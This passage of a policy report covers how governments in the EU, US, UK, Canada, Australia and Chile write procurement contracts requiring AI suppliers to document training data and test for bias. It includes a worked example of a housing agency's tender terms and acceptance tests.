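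An audit checks whether the supplier has kept its promises, so vague promises make the audit less useful. Annex G contains only the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." The annexes on transparency and human oversight are also blank, and the one on robustness and security is partly blank.

Annex G might require that the housing tool wrongly flag no more than 12% of correctly paid claimants in any named group, and that the gap between any two groups stay below 5 percentage points after allowing for the margin of error. The agency would measure both on its own private claims at an agreed threshold. It should add an acceptance test to the main contract because the model clauses define delivery as when the supplier says the system is ready.

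### Products built on another company's model

According to a note in the clauses, Article 3 assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data. The assumption holds for a company that trained its own ranking tool, but not for one that sells a letter-summarising service built on another firm's language model if that firm does not share the training text.

The clauses define datasets as "all data sets used in the development of the AI System", which, read literally, includes the language model's training text. A supplier that signs Article 3 unchanged would therefore be promising things about data it has never seen. The agency might be able to act if those promises proved false, but it would know no more about the data.

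The amended AI Act, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires the supplier of a high-risk system and the developer of a model inside it to make a written agreement once the duties for high-risk systems apply. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other assistance that the supplier needs to comply. The rule also covers general-purpose models released under open-source licences, and companies that break it can face fines. But it does not expressly require the developer to show the supplier its training data.

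When a company turns another firm's system into a high-risk one, for example by selling a general chatbot as a tool for assessing benefit claims, the original developer must provide technical documentation, explain known limitations and give access for testing. It has no such duty if it clearly stated that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Developers could include this statement in their standard terms, so an agency needs to read those terms as well as its own supplier's.

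Article 10 has no express exception for data that another company used to train a model, so it is unclear how far a supplier must investigate that data.

For now, the agency could limit Article 3 of the clauses to data the supplier controls, such as the letters it used for fine-tuning and testing. It could list the language model's training text in Annex B as third-party data that the supplier cannot hand over, and ask for a copy of the supplier's agreement with the developer. It would then have to rely on tests that compare the summaries across groups. This avoids an empty promise about the training text, but it leaves the largest dataset without any guarantee of quality.

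### Are contracts enough?

Sanchez-Graells, who studies public procurement law, criticises the model clauses' blank annexes in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, a pair of commentaries on the 2023 and 2025 versions. Sanchez-Graells argues that the clauses leave almost everything important to technical standards or to negotiation, and uses the term "regulatory tunnelling" for the way contracts then pass on any weaknesses in those standards, whose governance does not ensure strong protection for the public.

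If no suitable standard exists, the buyer has to fill in the annexes. A small town without AI specialists may copy a standard, negotiate with a supplier that knows far more, or ask bidders to propose their own accuracy levels, so others largely set the rules. A buyer with enough expertise to write good annexes would probably have developed similar terms without the clauses. Sanchez-Graells also warns that the clauses could make officials believe they have dealt with risks that remain.

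The problem is greater for systems outside the high-risk category. Sanchez-Graells notes that the light version of the clauses published in 2023 had no default terms on quality management, corrective action or audits. A town that used it to buy a tool for scoring permit applications would have had to know to add those terms itself.

The criticism is convincing on accuracy, since a supplier cannot fail to meet a level that nobody has written down. It is less convincing on dataset rights and audits, because the rights to inspect a supplier's premises and to have the agency's data destroyed are specific and do not depend on a future standard. A small agency might not think to ask for these rights on its own.

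The clauses are also available now. An agency that signs them in December 2026 can hold its supplier to data duties a year before those duties apply to new Annex III systems, and more than three years before the deadline for many existing ones. It can also ask the supplier for the documentation without waiting for a regulator. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* adds a commentary on how to adapt them, although Sanchez-Graells finds the commentary of little practical help.

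Sanchez-Graells proposes that an independent authority approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them. One expert body could examine a product in depth, instead of leaving hundreds of towns to negotiate separately. It could also refuse a product when the supplier will not explain its data, which a town facing a deadline may be reluctant to do.

Such an authority would not replace local tests, since a tool it approved for city claimants could still fail in a farming region. Setting up the authority could also take years. Delays in establishing national regulators were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

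Sanchez-Graells also recommends a smaller step, publishing completed examples of each annex. A town buying a benefits tool could start with tested accuracy levels and limits on gaps between groups, then adjust the figures to its own caseload.

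## What do United States government contracts require on data and bias?

In the United States, suppliers' duties on data come mainly from instructions to federal agencies and from contract terms, not from a law like the EU AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which writes the instructions, issued two memos on the same day in April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

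In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025, M-26-04) explains how agencies should apply the order. The General Services Administration (GSA) then wrote a contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, which took effect on 19 October 2026.

### Two meanings of bias

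The April 2025 memos cover discrimination, including unequal errors between groups, while the executive order covers ideological bias, meaning that a language model's answers favour a political view.

A model can have either kind of bias without the other. Suppose the housing agency is a US federal agency and buys a language model to summarise claimants' letters. The model might give balanced answers to 200 pairs of political questions but omit facts more often when summarising letters in broken English. Another model might summarise everyone's letters equally well but add opinions about welfare.

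| Rule | AI it covers | Unequal errors between groups | Ideological slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | AI that agencies use, with most duties limited to high-impact uses | Impact assessment, and monitoring for breaches of civil rights law | Not addressed |
| M-25-22 | AI that agencies buy | Contracts must support M-25-21 and allow independent tests | Not addressed |
| Order 14319 and M-26-04 | Language models that agencies buy | Touched on, for example through comparisons between languages | Two "unbiased AI principles" |
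| GSAR 552.239-7001 | Language models that process government data | The government may test for "bias" | The government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

### High-impact uses

M-25-21 calls a use high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes detecting benefit fraud, deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit and identifying criminal suspects. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

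The housing agency's ranking tool is probably high-impact, even though staff decide whether a household was overpaid. A use can be high-impact even if people oversee the decision, and the tool largely determines whom the agency investigates.

Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. If the supplier will not share the model or its data, the agency must still test the system. It can send the system test cases and study the output, or give the supplier evaluation data and obtain the results. The first method makes it easier to keep the test private.

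The agency must also complete an impact assessment, in which it must summarise the data used to design, train, test and run the system, explain how they were collected and prepared, and judge whether they suit the purpose. Where applicable, the summary must describe what the data contain about groups protected by federal anti-discrimination law.

That does not require an agency to measure errors by group. The housing agency could truthfully write that its claims record age and sex but not race, without comparing the tool's errors between any groups. The assessment must also cover possible effects on civil rights and any planned measures against unlawful discrimination, which is a good reason to make the comparison. But M-25-21 sets no error rate, sample size or maximum acceptable gap between groups.

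Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it for changes in the data and for harmful effects, including possible breaches of civil rights law.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document that their high-impact uses met these requirements, and must stop any use that does not. There are two main exceptions:

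- A chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary of it.
- Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them, although agencies should still follow the requirements where practicable.

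The exemption for pilots could matter a great deal, because it might cover a US federal agency running a live pilot like Amsterdam's, which included 1,582 real applicants. Applicants should be able to opt out "when possible", but an agency looking for fraud would probably say that letting them opt out was not possible.

M-25-21 also does not count a system as AI if people wrote all the rules that determine its behaviour. It would therefore not require an impact assessment for a federal system that spread annual earnings evenly over the year, as Robodebt did, even if the system caused thousands of false debts.

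The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, notes that M-25-21 leaves more to each agency than the Biden-era memo it replaced, which makes consistent implementation harder. For example, two agencies could buy the same tool and both reasonably say they had tested it, even if one ran it on 5,000 claims and the other ran it on a few dozen and described the fields in the training data.

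### What agencies must put in contracts

M-25-22 connects these duties to the purchase. An agency that expects a high-impact use must tell bidders what documentation they will have to provide, and it should ask for enough information to complete the impact assessment. This helps the housing agency because bidders learn, before they set a price, that they will have to describe their training claims.

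The contract must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months. For independent evaluations, OMB requires agencies to use data they have defined themselves. This data should be as close as possible to the data in real use, and the supplier should not have access to it. The supplier must give the agency enough access and time to finish the evaluation.

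An agency may let the supplier run the tests instead, but must then monitor the work closely. The results must be detailed enough for someone to verify or reproduce them, if practicable. A table of scores and outcomes for each claim would meet that standard, but an overall accuracy figure of 86% would not. The contract also cannot stop the agency from sharing test results internally.

OMB only encourages some of the other terms that a buyer would want. One would require a new version to meet performance standards before the supplier releases it, and another would make the supplier return to the old version if the new one fails. M-25-21 also recommends, but does not require, documenting the provenance of training data. Neither April memo provides contract wording on the mix of groups in the training data, so each agency has to draft its own.

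M-25-22 does not apply to common commercial products in which AI is only an added feature, such as a word processor that suggests text. It does apply if the agency mainly wants the product for its AI.

The ban on using non-public agency data to train commercial AI without consent can also leave gaps in a model's training data. A general model may lack text like the letters from seasonal workers, and its developer can't train it on those letters unless the agency agrees. An agency that wants the model to work better for this group could consent to the use of a small set of letters with personal details removed, or pay for a separate version tuned on the letters.

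### The "unbiased AI principles"

The July 2025 order sets two principles for language models that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

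The administration says it wants agencies to get reliable answers free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". This is a legitimate concern for a buyer, because a model that slanted its summary of a claimant's letter to suit a political view would mislead the staff who read the summary. On a Lawfare podcast, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein contrasted the order's preamble, which attacks diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, with the part that has legal effect.

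Retraining a model so that it omits fewer facts from some people's letters fits the first principle, because it makes the model's answers more accurate. Some suppliers may worry that correcting errors for one racial group could look ideological, but M-25-21, which the order did not repeal, lists output that discriminates on the basis of a protected characteristic among the risks of AI.

M-26-04 tells agencies what to ask suppliers for. Every tender for a language model must request four things:

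- a policy on acceptable uses
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer built and tested the product
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

A supplier can meet the second request with a model card that contains little information about training data. OMB acknowledges that few suppliers produce all three types of card. An agency that wants to know which languages or regions the training text covers should therefore ask specifically for a data card.

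Agencies can request more if the planned use justifies it, for instance if the public will use the model directly. They can ask about training steps that affect accuracy, hidden instructions to the model, and any changes made to comply with foreign or state regulations. They can also ask for the results of the supplier's bias tests and an explanation of the method. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where possible.

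OMB's example of a bias test uses paired prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for the best arguments for raising a tax and then for cutting it, and compare how often the model refuses, adds warnings or gives a weaker answer. The method resembles the comparison of fluent and rewritten letters in the section on audits, but it varies the political view instead of the writer's English. A supplier can therefore submit good results on this test without having measured errors for any group of claimants. The closest thing to such a measurement in M-26-04 is a remark that some agencies will need to compare performance across languages.

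Many agencies buy language models through resellers. M-26-04 acknowledges that what these agencies can find out about a model depends on whether the developer cooperates. Free open-source models are exempt from the contract requirements, though agencies should still check them before use.

Agencies must make the main requirements of M-26-04 a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a breach. They need to change existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. Lawfare calls this a "free pass" for current suppliers. It also asks how a language model is supposed to determine whether an analysis is accurate. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

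### What the GSA clause covers

GSA's clause turns parts of these policies into contract terms. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intends the clause for contracts that other agencies can also order from, such as the Federal Supply Schedule. GSA adopted it as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that its buyers must follow without waiting for formal rulemaking to finish. The deviation remains policy until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a regulation.

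The clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot or another product in which a language model is a material feature, and the model receives or produces government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause does not apply to a contract if only the supplier's internal systems use the model. The clause also covers document and productivity tools that use language models, though M-25-22 may exempt some of them as common commercial products.

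The clause's title refers to "safeguarding" data, and much of it is about who may see and use the government's data. That has little to do with whether the supplier's training data are complete or representative. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes the terms that are more useful for finding bias:

| Subject | What the final clause says |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The supplier must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty |
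| Testing | The government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and other factors it chooses |
| Changes | The supplier has seven days to report a material change that materially increases biased output or makes answers less truthful |
| Suspension | The government can stop using the model at any time |

On request, suppliers must also provide documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles".

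The housing agency could use the testing term for either kind of bias. The term lists "bias" separately from "unsolicited ideological content", and the government can add its own factors. The agency could therefore run its 400 pairs of letters through the model and compare omissions. It would still have to decide in advance what gap is too large, and write that figure into the order if it wants the supplier to fix the problem.

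Whether a supplier must report a change depends on what counts as material. Suppose a system's omission rate is 5 percentage points higher for letters in broken English than for letters in fluent English, and the gap is 8 points after an update. If each figure comes from a different set of letters and has a margin of error of 3 points, the 3-point increase has a margin of error of about 4 points. The supplier could attribute the increase to chance or call it immaterial. It may also never have measured the gap, and so have nothing to report. A buyer can avoid this dispute by requiring notice of every new version and repeating its own tests.

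### The dispute over the drafts

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of the clause, was released in March and required contracting officers to include the clause in every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The revised draft of 17 June, described in Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), covered only language models. The first draft therefore covered a ranking tool with no language model, but the later ones did not.

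The June draft also dropped a licence that would have let the government use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft gave suppliers notice and a chance to fix a breach before the government ended a contract for cause, and let them keep trade secrets out of their documentation. The trade-secret protection is understandable, but suppliers may claim the make-up of their training data as a trade secret. A buyer could then ask for counts of cases by group and region instead.

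Suppliers still objected to the revised clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that criticised the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The Professional Services Council, a trade association, welcomed several revisions but argued that developers who publish a model's weights could not realistically meet duties passed down from a contractor they may never have dealt with (PSC, 2026).

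Under the June draft, the government could test models for bias without revealing its method. A supplier whose contract ended because of such a test would have to pay for the system's removal. Suppliers might also face claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises fraud against the government. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told NOTUS that this was a "huge penalty" for such a "mushy framework", because whoever is in power might decide what counts as true.

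Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, for the same reason that the housing agency keeps its test claims private, but keeping the standard secret is harder to defend. A supplier can accept not seeing the 400 letters in advance if it knows that the agency will count omitted facts and allow a gap of no more than 3 points. Tillipman's objection is strongest for political questions, where people disagree about the right answer, and weaker for summaries, which staff can check against the letter.

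Civil-liberties groups objected to the policy behind the clause as well as its wording. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the administration had weakened safeguards against civil rights abuses and could use the new rules to push companies to make their public models more biased. Healthcare companies and landlords also use commercial models, so the harm could spread beyond government. The warning about biased models is a prediction of how officials would use the rules, and the final clause gives them less room to pressure companies in this way.

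The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warned about crude filters. ChatGPT once refused to answer questions about the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain because OpenAI had filtered his name, but it answered when his middle initial was included. A supplier that used such filters to keep a model away from political subjects could make it worse at ordinary work. For example, a filter might stop it from summarising a letter in which a claimant blames a government policy for the loss of their job.

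The final clause addressed some of these complaints. It removed most references to the "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. After termination for cause, a supplier now owes at most 25% of the affected order's value for removing the system. Duties now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. But the government can now suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed the problem.

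*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Tillipman welcomed the changes and said they showed how unworkable the requirement had been. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, expected the shorter version to do much less harm, but warned that officials could still use the accuracy term to put political pressure on suppliers. EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, agreed that the government should test models for bias, but was concerned that nobody knows what "unsolicited ideological content" means.

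The clause no longer lists the principles, but suppliers must still document their tests against them. The principles remain in the order and M-26-04, so a supplier now has to look outside its contract to find out what it is supposed to prove.

The new definition of a "fully open model" requires its training, validation and test datasets, code and parameters to be available for public inspection. Contractors do not have to pass the clause's rules on foreign ownership and control down to the developers of these models. This exemption does not cover "open-weight" models, whose parameters are public but whose training data is not. The distinction gives developers a small reason to publish their data, though the data may still be incomplete or unrepresentative.

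### What is left for a scoring tool

The housing agency's ranking tool has no language model, so neither M-26-04 nor the GSA clause requires its supplier to do anything. If the supplier adds a chatbot that explains the scores, the clause would probably cover the chatbot but not the scores.

The tool still falls under the April 2025 memos, which are more relevant to unequal errors. The agency has to assess the data, test the tool and secure the right to keep testing it. But it has no ready-made clause for this, so it would have to write its own terms on error rates by group, counts of training claims and corrections to labels. The European model clauses are a better starting point than GSA's clause, even though some of their annexes are blank.

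Narrowing the clause to language models made it more workable, since a duty to acknowledge uncertainty makes little sense for face-matching software. But it also left federal buyers without standard terms for scoring tools, face matching and fixed rules, the older technologies that caused most of the harm documented in earlier sections.

Government-wide regulation has not filled the gap. In October 2026, industry and legal experts were urging the council that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, to set standards for AI. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) notes that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids.

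### Defence and state agencies

M-26-04 applies to the military departments, but none of the three OMB memos binds national security systems. M-26-04 would therefore cover a model that summarises letters for a military pensions office, but not one inside an intelligence system. OMB encourages agencies to apply M-26-04 to national security systems where practicable and otherwise refers them to defence policies, such as the Department of War's strategy for responsible AI.

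The federal memos do not bind state agencies, which run many benefit systems, as Michigan did with MiDAS. From February 2024, a 2023 Connecticut law, Public Act 23-16, required state agencies to assess an AI system's likely impact before putting it into use, and to ensure it would not result in unlawful discrimination. An agency could make this assessment after signing the contract, when it has less power to demand changes.

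California's 2024 guidelines on generative AI put more of the work before the purchase, telling state bodies to assess the risks, prepare their data and test models adequately. Like GSA's clause, they would not cover a ranking tool that has no generative model, whereas Connecticut's law covers AI more broadly.

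## Who is answerable for the data, the public body or the supplier?

The main UK authority on this question is the Court of Appeal's 2020 judgment in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*. Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. The force licensed the software, NeoFace Watch, from the Japanese company NEC.

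Bridges claimed that the police had never properly checked whether NeoFace Watch was biased, but did not claim that it was. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The duty governs how an authority reaches a decision, not what it decides, so Bridges could win without showing that the software had treated anyone unequally.

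### What the police knew about the training data

Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave expert evidence, explained that such software can be less accurate for one group if the training data is imbalanced between groups. Jain added that the police did not seem to know which data NEC had used, so they could hardly confirm whether the software was biased.

Paul Roberts, a manager at an NEC subsidiary, replied that the exact make-up, scale and sources of the data were commercially sensitive. He said only that the data included roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. Jain answered that this was not enough to rule out bias. Roberts gave these assurances in response to the lawsuit, so the police had not sought even this much before they used the software.

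One of the force's own officers reviewed 290 alerts and found that 124 of the 188 for men were false (66%), as were 84 of the 102 for women (82%). Some of the false alerts for women involved two people whose faces were so generic that the software matched them unusually often. The officer concluded that there was no sign of bias.

These percentages are the share of alerts that were wrong, not false positive rates. To calculate those rates, the police needed to know how many men and women had passed the cameras without triggering an alert, but the system deleted its images of these people almost immediately. If 40,000 men and 40,000 women had passed, the false positive rate would have been 0.31% for men and 0.21% for women. If only 20,000 women had passed, their rate would have been 0.42%, higher than the men's. The Court of Appeal accepted that deleting the images was a safeguard, but held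 that the software might still have a built-in bias that someone needed to test for.

### What the equality duty requires

The Court of Appeal ruled that the police had not done all they reasonably could to meet the equality duty. It wrote that NEC's secrecy "may be understandable", but that the duty is "non-delegable", so a public authority cannot pass it to anyone else. The police could not rely on officers checking each match either, because people also misidentify faces and these checks do not show whether the software is biased. The duty applied even during a trial, and the judges thought it was, if anything, more important to gather information before or during one. US federal rules, by contrast, let agencies exempt some pilots.

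The duty requires only reasonable steps. The judges did not order the police to obtain NEC's training data, but they criticised the force for never having satisfied itself about bias "either directly or by way of independent verification". An independent test of errors by group might well have been enough. It would also have been more informative than a count of the faces in the training data, since balanced data do not guarantee equal error rates across groups.

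An authority that tests a system, finds a gap and weighs it seriously can still use the system without breaching the equality duty, though it could face a separate discrimination claim. Bridges won only a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully.

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, treat the case as a question of who must test a government algorithm for discrimination, the government or the person affected. They welcome the court's guidance. The guidance sensibly places the task on the government, because a passer-by has no access to the software, while a police force can refuse to buy it unless the supplier permits a test.

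The UK Government takes the same position in its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (February 2025), which tells public bodies that responsibility for a decision that AI makes or supports "always rests with the public organisation". The Government Digital Service's *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) explains that the guidance covers machine learning in general as well as generative AI, so it applies to tools that rank claims.

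The Playbook advises buyers to focus on data quality and bias when they write their requirements, and to consult lawyers before they sign. It also tells them to define the supplier's responsibilities and liability in the contract and to set audit requirements. The UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* adds that teams should assess how representative their data are and comply with the equality duty. A supplier's liability to the buyer depends on the contract, not on the judgment or this advice.

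### How Canada, Australia and Chile place the duty on the buyer

| Rules | Duty on data | When it applies | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Test data and model for bias, and check that data are relevant, accurate and up to date | Before launch, and again after significant changes | Expert reviewers and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat |
| Australia's technical standard for AI | Define quality criteria and validate data against the system's purpose | When the agency prepares and selects data | The agency itself |
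| Chile's standard bidding documents | Terms on data protection, transparency and discrimination | From the tender onwards | The Comptroller General for the standard wording, the buyer for the system |

The table gives the Canadian duty as it stood in the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The wording "relevant, accurate and up to date" omits representativeness, but the Secretariat's mandatory questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, includes a question on how the department ensures that its data are representative. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed extending the data check expressly to training data.

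The Directive covers many systems that US and EU rules may miss. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to fraud scores, summaries that help officials decide on eligibility, and pilots that affect real people. It also covers rule-based systems that replace or assist human judgement. A department must reassess a system when it starts using the system on a different population, which is when training data are most likely to stop being representative. But the Directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency or national security systems. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to The Button Newsletter.

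The questionnaire gives each system an impact level from I to IV, which determines the safeguards. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the questions about data account for 55 of those points, more than any other area. A system that scores 90 points (53%) is at Level III, where a person must make the final decision and the head of the department must approve the system. If the department also earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, the system's risk score falls by 15%, to 76.5 points (45%). That puts it at Level II, where neither safeguard is compulsory.

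The scoring can understate the risk of purchased systems. The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On a risk question, the lowest score means the least risk, so a department whose supplier refuses to explain its data could receive a lower impact level than one whose supplier admits to a problem.

Before a Canadian federal department launches an automated decision system, at least one expert must review it if it is rated Level II or III, and at least two if it is rated Level IV. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department must obtain the supplier's documents for the reviewers, including where the data came from and evidence of bias tests. The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, so the guide recommends people from outside the department and asks them to disclose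 conflicts of interest. Reviewers do not necessarily repeat the supplier's tests, and a reviewer who only reads the results will not find faults that those tests missed.

Australia's standard is more detailed about data but has less outside checking. Under *Statement 16*, agencies must define criteria for data quality but only "should" profile the data and manage labels. It suggests giving one business area responsibility for data quality and watching for changes along the supply chain. A second statement requires agencies to validate their data and lists "diversity" as one technique, meaning that the data represent "a variety of data points". This is a weak test, since 40,000 housing claims with only a handful from seasonal workers would arguably pass it. Neither statement names an outside body to check the agency's work.

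Chile puts the duty for data quality into the terms of the purchase. ChileCompra, the national purchasing agency, has standard bidding documents for data science and AI projects. The Comptroller General, who reviews whether government acts are lawful, approves standard documents of this kind before agencies use them. With standard documents, a small agency doesn't have to draft its own terms, and bidders know what to expect. However, the Comptroller General approves the wording and does not test the product, so the buyer still has to compare the supplier's data with the population it serves.

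### One tender, from specification to remedy

Suppose the housing agency is buying its ranking tool for $2 million. It sets these terms in the tender, while bidders are still competing.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Population benchmark | The agency attaches counts of its caseload by age, disability, type of work and region. Bidders supply matching counts of their training claims and explain any group with less than half its share of the caseload |
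| Provenance | Bidders state who collected the claims, when, why and how caseworkers selected them. They may answer "unknown" |
| Acceptance | The tool wrongly flags at most 12% of correctly paid people in each named group, with gaps below 5 percentage points, both after allowing for the margin of error. It also finds at least 75% of overpaid claims |
| Audit | An independent auditor may inspect the training data under a confidentiality agreement |
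| Updates | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of each new version, and the agency tests it before use |
| Faults | The supplier reports any fault in its data within five working days of learning of it |
| Repair | The supplier has 60 days to correct a fault, at its own expense |
| Payment | The supplier receives $1 million only after the tool passes the acceptance test |
| Termination | The agency may end the contract after a second failed test, a missed repair deadline or a false statement about the data |

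The 75% requirement rules out a tool that meets both limits by flagging nobody.

As described in the section on audits, seasonal workers' claims make up only 1% of the winning bidder's data, compared with 8% of the caseload, so the bidder has to explain the difference. It says that most of its claims came from the capital and that it expects the tool to pass anyway. It also bought 6,000 of the claims from another firm and doesn't know how caseworkers selected them. The agency gives the bid fewer marks for this, but "unknown" is an honest answer. The supplier promises in the contract that its answers are true, so the agency could claim compensation for a false one.

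In the acceptance test, the tool wrongly flags 8% of salaried claimants and 19% of seasonal workers, so the agency withholds the $1 million. The supplier obtains 3,000 reviewed claims from a rural agency and retrains the tool. On new claims, the retrained tool wrongly flags 8% of salaried claimants and 9% of seasonal workers. With the sample sizes from the section on audits, both results are within the limits, so the agency pays.

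Ten months later, the supplier announces an update. The agency runs both versions on the same claims, finds that the gap has grown to 7 points and keeps the old version. A buyer should insist on this test even if the supplier has only retrained the model. Under the Government of Canada's guide, retraining does not count as a modification unless it significantly affects how the system works. But Amsterdam kept the same type of model and the same variables, and still reversed which nationalities the model wrongly flagged more often.

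In the second year, another customer tells the supplier that 1,500 training claims have swapped labels, with "overpaid" recorded as "correct" and vice versa. The supplier has to tell the housing agency within five days, even though the agency has noticed nothing. The agency stops using the scores while the supplier corrects the labels and retrains the tool. If the supplier misses the 60-day deadline, the agency can terminate the contract. Without a duty to report, the supplier could have waited for the next routine update without telling the agency.

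The audit term would let the agency check that the supplier had found all the swapped labels. Under Canada's Directive, the government similarly keeps the right to test proprietary systems for a specific audit, investigation or court case, and may authorise outsiders to do so. The EU model clauses described in the section on Europe also include audit rights.

The UK Government suggests two further contract terms, covering the supplier's help in defending a legal challenge and in transferring the project to a successor. South Wales Police depended on its supplier's goodwill for evidence when a claimant sued, and the first term would prevent that. The second makes a threat to end the contract more credible, because the agency can realistically replace the supplier.

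Rejecting a faulty tool at the acceptance test protects the housing agency better than suing the supplier for compensation afterwards, because suppliers often cap their liability, for example at the price of the contract. If wrong decisions led to a settlement as large as Michigan's $20 million, a $2 million cap would leave the agency to pay at least $18 million.

### Who bears a fault in the agency's own records?

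A sensible contract makes each side responsible for the data it controls. If the supplier trained the tool on its own incorrect labels, the supplier pays for the repair. If the agency gives the tool income data that is two years old, the agency pays, because the supplier can't update that data by retraining the tool.

Many faults involve both sides. Suppose the agency sends claims with the hours worked left blank, and the supplier fills the blanks with zeros. The agency is responsible for the missing hours and the supplier for the zeros. The contract should require the supplier to document how it treats blanks and to warn the agency about obvious problems, such as an income field that nobody has updated for two years. A supplier that notices such a problem and says nothing should share the cost.

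The agency can often find the cause of wrong flags by correcting the live records and running the tool again. Suppose the tool wrongly flagged 100 households. After staff update the incomes, the same version of the tool flags only 40 of them. Outdated incomes explain the other 60, which are the agency's responsibility. The remaining 40 suggest a fault in the model, but the supplier's data isn't necessarily the cause, because the supplier may have tuned the tool on the agency's own faulty claims. Both sides should therefore keep an unaltered copy of the data the agency originally supplied.

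This division of responsibility only settles whether the agency or the supplier pays. The agency is always answerable to a household that receives an incorrect demand for money, because the agency made the decision and the household has no contract with the supplier.

### Trade secrets, cost and competition

Suppliers often argue, as NEC did in the Bridges case, that details of their training data are commercially confidential. The data may have taken years to collect, and a competitor could benefit from knowing the sources. But counts by group, a confidential audit and the agency's own tests would reveal little to a competitor. The objection is stronger when the source itself is secret, for instance if a supplier has exclusive access to another country's claims. The agency could then agree that the supplier will name the source only to the auditor and give the agency only a description of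 how officials there selected the claims.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat warns departments that licences and trade secrets may restrict their ability to test a system, and advises them to consult lawyers at the concept stage. An agency that waits until after signing to request a test may find that its licence forbids it.

Trade secrets can also conflict with the rights of people subject to automated decisions. Crowell & Moring's *Europe's Highest Court Compels Disclosure of Automated Decision-Making Procedures and Principles* describes a ruling that entitles them to relevant information about how the system used their data. The ruling concerns explanations to individuals, so it gives a public buyer no right to the training set. But the buyer may have to provide such an explanation, which is another reason to require the supplier's help in the contract.

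Testing takes a lot of staff time. Reviewing about 960 seasonal workers' claims at two hours each would take 1,920 hours. In the example, though, retraining cut the false positive rate for seasonal workers from 19% to 9%. The agency pays about 7,200 seasonal households correctly, so retraining spares 720 of them a false flag. If staff would have spent two hours on each flag, the agency saves 1,440 hours every time it runs the whole caseload through the tool.

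For a smaller group, such as the 2,000 tenants under 21, the same improvement would save only 360 hours, so the main reason to test such groups is the harm to people wrongly flagged. The agency can reduce the work per test by using the same private claims for every bidder and for later updates. It can also test less when mistakes would do less harm, since a tool that sorts incoming post does not need the same tests as one that selects people for investigation.

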